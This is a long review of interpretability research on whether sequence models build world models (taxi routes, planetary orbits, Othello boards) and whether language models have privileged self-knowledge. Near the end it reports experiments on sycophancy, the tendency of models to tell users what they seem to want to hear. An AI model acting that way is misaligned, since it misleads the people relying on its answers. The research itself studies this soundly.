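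The errors came later, in the continuations. The researchers kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. When the destination was at most four moves away, the compression score was 0.983. When the destination was more than 60 moves away, the score was 0.167, although the network's position at the end of each route was still correct. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. At the higher rate, an 85-move continuation has about a 54% chance of containing an illegal move, and the test samples 30 continuations for each pair.

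A high score can also be misleading. After just 200 training steps, the smaller network scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. A poor network can gain points on this measure by producing the same wrong continuations after two different histories.

### How much a stronger position signal repairs

If the main fault is that the network loses track of its position, supplying the correct position should fix much of the damage. After every move, the researchers added the direction representing the true intersection to the activations at layer 11.

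| Test | Without the edit | With the edit | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The detours here forced the least likely legal move three-quarters of the time. More than a quarter of those rides still failed with the edit, so most of the problem remained. The edit strengthens the correct signal but doesn't remove the noise, which may explain some of the remaining failures. Others have little to do with whether moves are legal. In about 11% of detour rides without the edit, the taxi stopped somewhere other than its destination.

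The repair also depends on the researchers calculating the true position and supplying it to the network. Its success shows that later layers can use a strong position signal, but not that the network could produce one unaided on such rides.

### Other training data and other objectives

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on two networks from Vafa and colleagues, one trained on shortest paths and the other on noisy shortest paths, and on two smaller networks from Teoh and colleagues trained on random walks. An intersection counts as "well decoded" if the averaging method identifies it on at least 90% of visits.

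| Network | Intersections well decoded | Position edit works in over half of scenes | Next intersection found by probe | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

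The original verdict largely holds for the first two networks. They have a working goal compass, which may help them on ordinary trips, but show little sign of an accurate street map. The decoding scores do understate what they encode. In a separate run on the shortest-path network, a trained probe read the current position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaging method. But edits using the probe's directions worked even less often than edits using the averages, so the extra information is not evidence that the network uses a map.

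The kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The noisy-path network is the same size as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens in training (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), though from fewer distinct routes. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa attributes the advantage of random sequences to their wider range of moves.

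The last network in the table was trained with a different objective. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so predicting the next move does not require it to summarise the ride so far. In *next-latent prediction*, Teoh and colleagues also train a second, small network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next move. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the current state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. Since the streets determine where each move leads, this objective should encourage the transformer to encode the streets.

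The next-latent network encoded streets better, by the probe's measure, than an ordinary network of the same size and training length. A wrong intersection became strongest on 0.24% of the next-latent network's steps and 0.56% of the ordinary network's. The next-latent network's advantage on the hardest detours was only one percentage point, whereas it had been ten points with the random detours that Teoh and colleagues used.

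Zhong and colleagues found that training models to predict several moves ahead, even on shortest-path data, improved compression and detour performance, but they tested detours at only 1% of moves.

The street test that injects an intersection and a move worked poorly on the small networks, which complicates the account of the large one. The correct next intersection ranked in the top five for 40% of streets in the ordinary small network and 17.5% in the next-latent one. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more, because the artificial ride supplies only one earlier position and these networks may need several. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that the better navigators represent streets comes mainly from the probe.

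Overlap between directions does not by itself determine how often a network gets lost. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees in the large network and 42 degrees in the next-latent network. The next-latent network's directions are therefore more crowded, yet it slips about a sixth as often. Longer training may help explain the difference, since both small networks went through the data six times and the large one only once.

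### Whether such a map is robust

The large random-walk network has a causal world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because simple functions recover the taxi's position from the network's activations and editing that position changes the network's moves. This finding contradicts Vafa and colleagues' claim that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". It does not refute their formal result, because a network that sometimes makes illegal moves does not meet their definition of recovery. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

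A network that makes an illegal move on about 26% of difficult detour rides is unreliable whatever map it contains, but the quality of its map affects what needs fixing. A network with a bad map has to relearn the streets, while one that loses track of its position may only need practice on long rides far from the goal. Beckmann and colleagues suggest such training but did not test it.

The fault is also hard to classify as a single kind of fragility. In one sense it is a failure of use, because the stored map stays accurate. But the current position is part of the state, so when a wrong intersection becomes strongest, the network's representation of the state is also wrong.

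*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues that it is hard to use findings about a network's internal mechanisms to describe how it will behave in other settings. The taxi networks support this. The large network did better than the small ones when researchers edited the taxi's position, but worse on long rides and detours, so the quality of the map did not predict which network would drive best. Beckmann and colleagues also did not test a road closure by deleting a street from the internal map and checking whether every route then avoided it. They only moved the taxi.

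### How far the explanation extends

A taxi network has a few thousand intersections, exact rules and a single task. Language models represent far more things, most of which researchers cannot list in advance, so repeating the whole analysis on them would be hard. Some evidence suggests they have similar interference. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that the overlap between features helps predict which combinations of concepts a language model will handle badly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ordinary inputs activate few features at once, but an attacker can construct inputs that activate combinations never found in natural data. Long rides far from the goal may have a similar effect on the taxi model without any attacker.

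Language models may also be better than the taxi network at correcting interference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that they respond differently to disturbances along feature directions than along other directions, as a network that corrects interference would have to. It is unclear how well such correction works on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), there is still little evidence from inside language models that work as agents, so when an agent loses track of its situation during a long task, the cause could be the same fault as in the taxi network or a quite different one.

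## Training on new tasks: planets and board positions

A world model should be useful for more than the task that produced it. A driver who learned a city's streets by taking passengers to the airport can also work out which fire station is closest to a school. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this flexibility in networks that predict sequences well, by giving each network a little training on a new task and examining how it generalised.

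Their main example comes from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to cannonballs and tides. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the team asked whether AI systems have yet made this step from accurate predictions to a more general law, not whether they ever could.

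### How the test works

A few examples never determine how a network should treat every other case. A network's *inductive bias* is the way it tends to generalise from the examples to new cases. If the network has a world model, it should favour answers that depend on the state of the world it models.

For a world with a finite number of states, Vafa and colleagues give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the new task, using 100 labelled inputs such as sequences of moves. Then they record its predictions for other inputs. They do this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

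What matters is how often the guesses for two inputs agree across the 100 fine-tuned copies. Two sequences that lead to the same state should always get the same guess. Random labels for two different states agree half the time, so the guesses for them should too. Let *a* be the actual rate of agreement for inputs with the same state and *b* the rate for inputs with different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale these into two scores for which 1 is perfect. Formulas that fit their description are

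*R* = 2*a* − 1 and *D* = 2(1 − *b*).

*R* measures whether the network respects states, and *D* measures whether it distinguishes them. For example, on the street with four junctions from the Manhattan discussion, two routes end at junction 2 and two at junction 3. The two junctions can be labeled in four ways, so the table gives each imaginary network's four guesses for each route.

| Route | Ends at | Network that tracks the junction | Network that merges 2 and 3 | Network that sees only the last move |
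|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| E, E, W | 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| E, E | 3 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| E, E, E, W | 3 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| *R* | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *D* | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last column, for instance, routes to the same junction agree half the time (*a* = 0.5), and routes to different junctions agree three-quarters of the time (*b* = 0.75). Neither score means much alone, because a network that guesses at random gets *R* = 0 but *D* = 1. If a network's guesses have nothing to do with the state, then *a* = *b* and the two scores add up to 1, so a sum above 1 indicates that the guesses depend on the state.

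### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on these sequences, 20 billion tokens in total, to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating a planet's last position would also give a high *R*², but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the last position.

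In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities. They compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

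They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between the bodies and *G* is a constant. On the orbits of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions.

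| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | *F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

None of these makes physical sense, and three do not include the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states and used their forces.

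The formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they only weakly support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set. When predictions are poor, a search for formulas can easily find different expressions for similar data.

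The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The force is proportional to that mass, but a light planet's path around a heavy star barely depends on it, so the network could infer almost nothing about the mass from the coordinates. This cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the network did not need the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and the search still gave an incorrect law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*).

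In an appendix, they tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet around a sun and the size of the force at 10 of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those in the table but also wrong. Only the distance changes within one solar system, so a model could have calculated every missing value from a single known one by treating the numbers as gravitational forces. Such models can state Newton's law when asked, so the poor predictions seem to come from not applying it. The test covered only five solar systems.

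### A short street and an Othello board

The researchers also tested five kinds of network on two simpler worlds, Othello and a street with five positions and three moves (left, right and stay). Besides transformers, they used two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2), all four of which pass a running summary from one token to the next. After training, each network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. For comparison, they ran the same test on untrained networks, which learned the new tasks from scratch.

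| Network | Street, untrained (*R*, *D*) | Street, trained (*R*, *D*) | Othello, untrained (*R*, *D*) | Othello, trained (*R*, *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
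| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

On the street task, the untrained transformer's scores added up to 1.01, about what we would expect if its guesses ignored the state. Training raised the sum to 1.16, compared with 1.70 for the LSTM. The transformer's weaker result is consistent with the point by Teoh and colleagues that transformers have little reason to summarise earlier tokens. All the networks did better on shorter streets.

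On Othello, the trained transformer did no better than the untrained one on *R* and worse on *D*. This could mean that learning Othello made the transformer less inclined to use the board, but it could also be that the untrained score is too high. Move sequences that lead to the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network can do well using only information about which squares the players have used. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues took 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves. However, the test also included the shorter beginnings of these openings, and two beginnings that contain different moves always lead to different boards, so the shortcut still works for many pairs.

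Results on other tasks in the same paper suggest that the trained transformer had learned a good deal about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict after each move whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on the task from scratch. It also did better on two similar tasks, about the discs along the edges and in each half of the board.

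Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on their test also did better on these tasks, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 in absolute value. In their main text, they combine the two scores as *R*/(1 − *D*). The untrained RNN scores about 23 on this formula, far above every other network, although it was among the worst on all three tasks. The link between the test and practical transfer is therefore less certain than the correlations suggest.

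### Enough of the board for the next move

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks keep only as much of the board state as they need to predict which moves are legal. Suppose it is Black's turn and A4 is the only empty square in its row. If B4 is white and C4 is black, Black can play A4 whatever colour the disc on D4 is. If D4's colour doesn't affect which moves are legal along other lines either, a network can get it wrong and still predict every legal move.

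To look for such errors, they took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. In one example, the network got several squares wrong, but its board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Mamba networks in particular often output wrong boards that had the right set of legal moves.

They also split the *D* score by whether the two boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five kinds of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same, both on Othello and on the street. This resembles the Manhattan network's tendency to give similar codes to intersections with the same legal moves.

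However, states with the same legal moves may also be alike in other ways. On the five-position street, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs of positions with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network with an accurate map might reasonably predict similar labels for neighbouring positions, which would also lower the first score.

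Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) provide better evidence in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained an Othello network and compared how accurately linear probes could read squares that affect the next legal moves and squares that do not. The probes were more accurate on the relevant squares, and the gap widened in deeper layers, but they were also better than chance on the irrelevant ones.

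Rofin and colleagues explained why a network learns irrelevant squares by tracing three contributions that training makes to the representation at a given move. The first comes directly from errors in predicting the next move. The second comes from errors in predicting later moves, because the network can use its earlier computations for those predictions. The third arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns about D4 when that square matters also affects its activations when the square doesn't matter. For irrelevant squares, the first contribution was indistinguishable from zero and the other two were positive.

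The networks therefore learn more than they need to predict the next move, although training favours the information that prediction requires. This also fits the high accuracy of earlier probes on Othello-GPT. A square that is irrelevant now may matter ten moves later, so tracking it helps a network that has to predict the whole game.

### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure with planets to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their network. Instead of taking coordinates as numbers, that network divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with its own randomly initialised vector. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system.

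Liu and colleagues searched the trained network's bin vectors for the direction that best matched the real coordinate. The fit had an *R*² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit along these directions, it broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map cannot calculate distances, let alone forces.

In experiments with simple waves, they found that fewer bins and more training data both improved the map:

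1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* (here not the score above) is the number of training tokens. Twice as many bins would therefore need about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The formula does not hold at the scale of the planetary experiment, though. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens it predicts an almost perfect map. Liu and colleagues did find that the gains slowed sharply with larger datasets.

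The network predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, so their precise coordinates must have been available somewhere in it, even though the readout recovered them with an *R*² of only 0.86. The coordinates could be stored nonlinearly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, or become clear only in later layers, so the poor map may be partly a failure of the readout.

Using continuous coordinates avoids the need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues had found that it worked less well. The likely reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a network predicting a long orbit feeds each prediction back in as input, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave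 better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

This network still did not represent forces precisely. What it represented depended on its *context length*, the number of earlier positions it could see. Linear probes gave these results:

| Context length | Forces, *R*² | Shape of the ellipse, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

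With a long context, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, as in Kepler's description of orbits, while with a short context it seems to calculate the force at each step, as in Newton's mechanics. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. The long-context networks also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favor networks that calculate forces.

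Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* argues that fitting ellipses makes the original network a Keplerian world model, and that a single task is not enough to identify which of several good world models is the true one. This is a fair objection to treating Newton's mechanics as the only acceptable answer. People can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. For a single planet around a star of known mass, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it contain all the information in its position and velocity. But Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates. They examined only the bin vectors in the network trained by Vafa and colleagues, so whether it also fits ellipses is unknown.

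### Whether the short context supplies the physics

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because Newton's equation of motion is second-order, which means that a planet's position and velocity determine its path once the force law is known. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The rest is the acceleration from the star's gravity. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the next one well therefore has to compute something very close to the force.

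The equation can also be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions, which makes the probe's success less surprising. If the activations contain the two input positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can roughly recover the force from any accurate network, whatever its method. The probes for the strength of the force are better evidence, because strength is not a weighted sum of positions.

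The repair also relies on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' simulations, where every star had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original data, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the Sun. A network would therefore need at least three of the planet's positions to work out the star's mass and the strength of its pull.

The short context thus supplies some of the physics, that two positions are enough. The network still had to learn from data that the force points towards the star and weakens with the square of the distance. Liu and colleagues say that their design choices "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That seems right for continuous coordinates and noise, but less so for the context length, which was taken from the equation itself. Training on more varied motion, as Liu suggests, would be a fairer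 test, because Newton's laws still apply to chaotic systems but fitting ellipses fails.

### Whether fine-tuning reached the model

A network may do poorly on a new task because it has no suitable representation, or because a small amount of fine-tuning did not make use of the one it has. The Othello results support the second explanation in at least some cases. The editing experiments showed that transformers trained on random Othello games represent the board and use that representation to choose moves, yet a transformer trained on the same kind of data scored poorly on the inductive-bias test.

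When the number of labelled examples increased from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's *R* fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its *D* rose from 0.36 to 0.85. It separated different boards much better but treated identical boards less consistently. With 100 examples, fine-tuning beyond 50 steps changed the scores little.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated the force task with a transformer of about the same size and the same number of bins (7,000), but only 100,000 training orbits. They tried several changes to the original training, then fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit. The last column below shows how closely the predicted forces matched the true forces in direction, where 1 is perfect.

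| Original training | Error in predicted orbits (squared Earth–Sun distances) | Direction of force after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Next position only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Also predicts angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Also predicts force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions, also predicts its own next internal state | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions, with a module for distances between bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |

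The network that predicted orbits most accurately was the worst in the table at learning forces, so predicting motion well does not ensure that a network is ready to learn about forces. The best result, 0.54, came from training that encouraged consistent changes in the internal state, which gives some support to the idea that the original network did poorly because of how it was trained. However, the force results come from one training run of each network, and even 0.54 is far from Newton's law.

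A network that had predicted forces during its original training scored only 0.28 after fine-tuning. If it already represented forces, fine-tuning should have brought them out, so the low score could mean that the test misses existing knowledge. But the network may never have learned forces properly. On one orbit that Christou and colleagues examined, a version of it trained with the additional internal-state objective did slightly worse than a constant arrow pointing in its average predicted direction.

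They also trained linear probes for acceleration on four networks without fine-tuning them. The probes' errors were about 99% as large as the error from always answering zero. This was true even for the network that did best after fine-tuning, so that network either learned most of its information about forces during fine-tuning or already stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read.

The short-context network built by Liu and colleagues would be better for checking the test, since probes can already read forces from it. Researchers could first edit its force representation and see whether the planet's predicted path bends as expected. If it does, but fine-tuning on a few known forces still fails, the test can miss a world model that the network uses. Liu and colleagues tried neither the edit nor the fine-tuning.

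## What models can predict about themselves

A language model can make correct predictions about itself without having privileged access. If it predicts that it will miss an obscure trivia question, the prediction may be based on information about itself, or only on how hard the question is for everyone. Much of the research therefore compares a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it.

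### Estimating its own knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Anthropic's models were *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that answers they gave a 70% probability were right 70% of the time. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. These probabilities are about the world rather than the model. So are the probabilities a model gives when it evaluates whether an answer it has just produced is correct, because it has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from anyone else's.

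Kadavath and colleagues added an output to a language model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would say "I know" the answer to a question and be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training used only questions without supporting text, but adding relevant text to the prompt also changed the estimate. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

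After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model could partly separate questions it would get right from those it would get wrong in other subjects. Its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing code and 0.61 for completing stories. Its estimates of whether it would be right were often poorly calibrated outside trivia, and in story completion they were low for nearly everything.

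The estimates might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points. In a second test, both models were trained to predict which questions B could answer, and B did better than A (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846). When the task was to predict which questions A could answer, the two did equally well. These results show at most a little self-knowledge beyond the ability to recognize hard questions.

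### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal inside models of whether they can recall facts about a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. One direction was active for "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active for "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men".

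Steering showed that these directions influence whether the smaller chat model answers a question. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which need that attention to retrieve facts about it. The effects on refusal were weaker in the two larger models tested.

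This self-model is narrow, but it meets the strict definition because it matches what the model can recall and affects what the model does. It might instead represent how famous a name is, since models can recall more about names that appear often in text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for equally common names that one model can recall facts about and another cannot.

The same signal has less influence on the model's answers about what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a model correctly identified lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal but answered that it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before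 the question. In both cases, the model seems to have the relevant information but not use it when reporting what it knows. Further training made the answers consistent in the second case.

### Games instead of self-descriptions

A model's answer to "Do you know this?" may also reflect how people usually answer such questions. Ackerman (2025) avoided this problem in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* by adapting experiments on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a trial they expect to fail.

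In the *Delegate Game*, a model receives a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions is in the prompt. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers, so a model that can predict which questions it would miss should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman had already recorded how each model answered the same questions outside the game.

A model could also do fairly well by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation that remained after controlling for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

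Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between answering a question correctly outside the game and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. Correctness is a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. How widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers is a more direct measure, and it predicted the decision better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

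Newer models generally did better, but even they often relied on misleading cues. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, tended to answer questions themselves when delegating would have scored higher, so their low correlations may understate how well they could judge their own knowledge. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever achieved a higher team score than the better player would have achieved alone. It did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

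The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman repeated a question, told the model that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing the earlier answer. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Models change some answers anyway, so in a comparison version Ackerman told them only that their answer had been lost in transmission. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the comparison and 60% in the game scores 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The best models scored about 0.5.

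Some models may have succeeded by choosing implausible options or by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed more answers on both sets of multiple-choice questions in ways these strategies could not explain. Even their success is puzzling, because picking at random among four options would change 75% of answers, and every model changed far fewer.

### One model predicting another

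A sharper test of privileged access compares a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model given the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned model A to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then fine-tuned a different model, B, on the same number of examples of A's behaviour. B should be able to learn any patterns in the examples that A can, but if A also has another source of information, it should do better than B on new kinds of prompts.

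| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain the result. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was less than one percentage point. The ability also depended on training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy, and the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer.

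In another experiment, Binder and colleagues taught GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it had not simply memorised a description of its old behaviour.

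Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own response. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a network probably cannot work out a long response internally before writing the first word. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

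The advantage also disappeared for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would influence its answer, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Predicting sycophancy is much more important for safety than predicting the second letter of a word.

### Outsiders that are almost identical

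GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models differ in many ways, not because Llama has special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore used some models that were almost identical to the ones they had to predict. Its 21 open models included versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting weights.

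They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ that differ in one grammatical feature, the direct measure is

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

which is positive if the model finds the first sentence more probable. The other measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model about the sentences, for instance which is better English, and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model can consult its own sense of the language, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches that of a near-copy.

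The researchers found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. The result was the same when the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text, including when the text was a random sequence of words with no correct continuation.

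The test had limited power to detect a small advantage, because even within a single model the correlation between the two grammar measures never exceeded 0.25. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models needed. So the two findings are compatible, and fine-tuning may produce an ability that ordinary models lack. But if Llama predicts itself by simulating its own response, a near-copy with the same training could probably simulate it almost as well. Whether Llama's self-prediction would still count as introspection then depends on how introspection is defined.

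### Guessing the temperature

The dispute about how to define introspection centres on the temperature setting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants fails this test, because it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Its judgement of its own temperature may pass, because a high temperature makes its text more erratic and the model can infer the setting from that text.

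In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues object that a self-report can be accurate, and caused by the state it describes, without offering anything an outside observer could not provide. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

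In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models had to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

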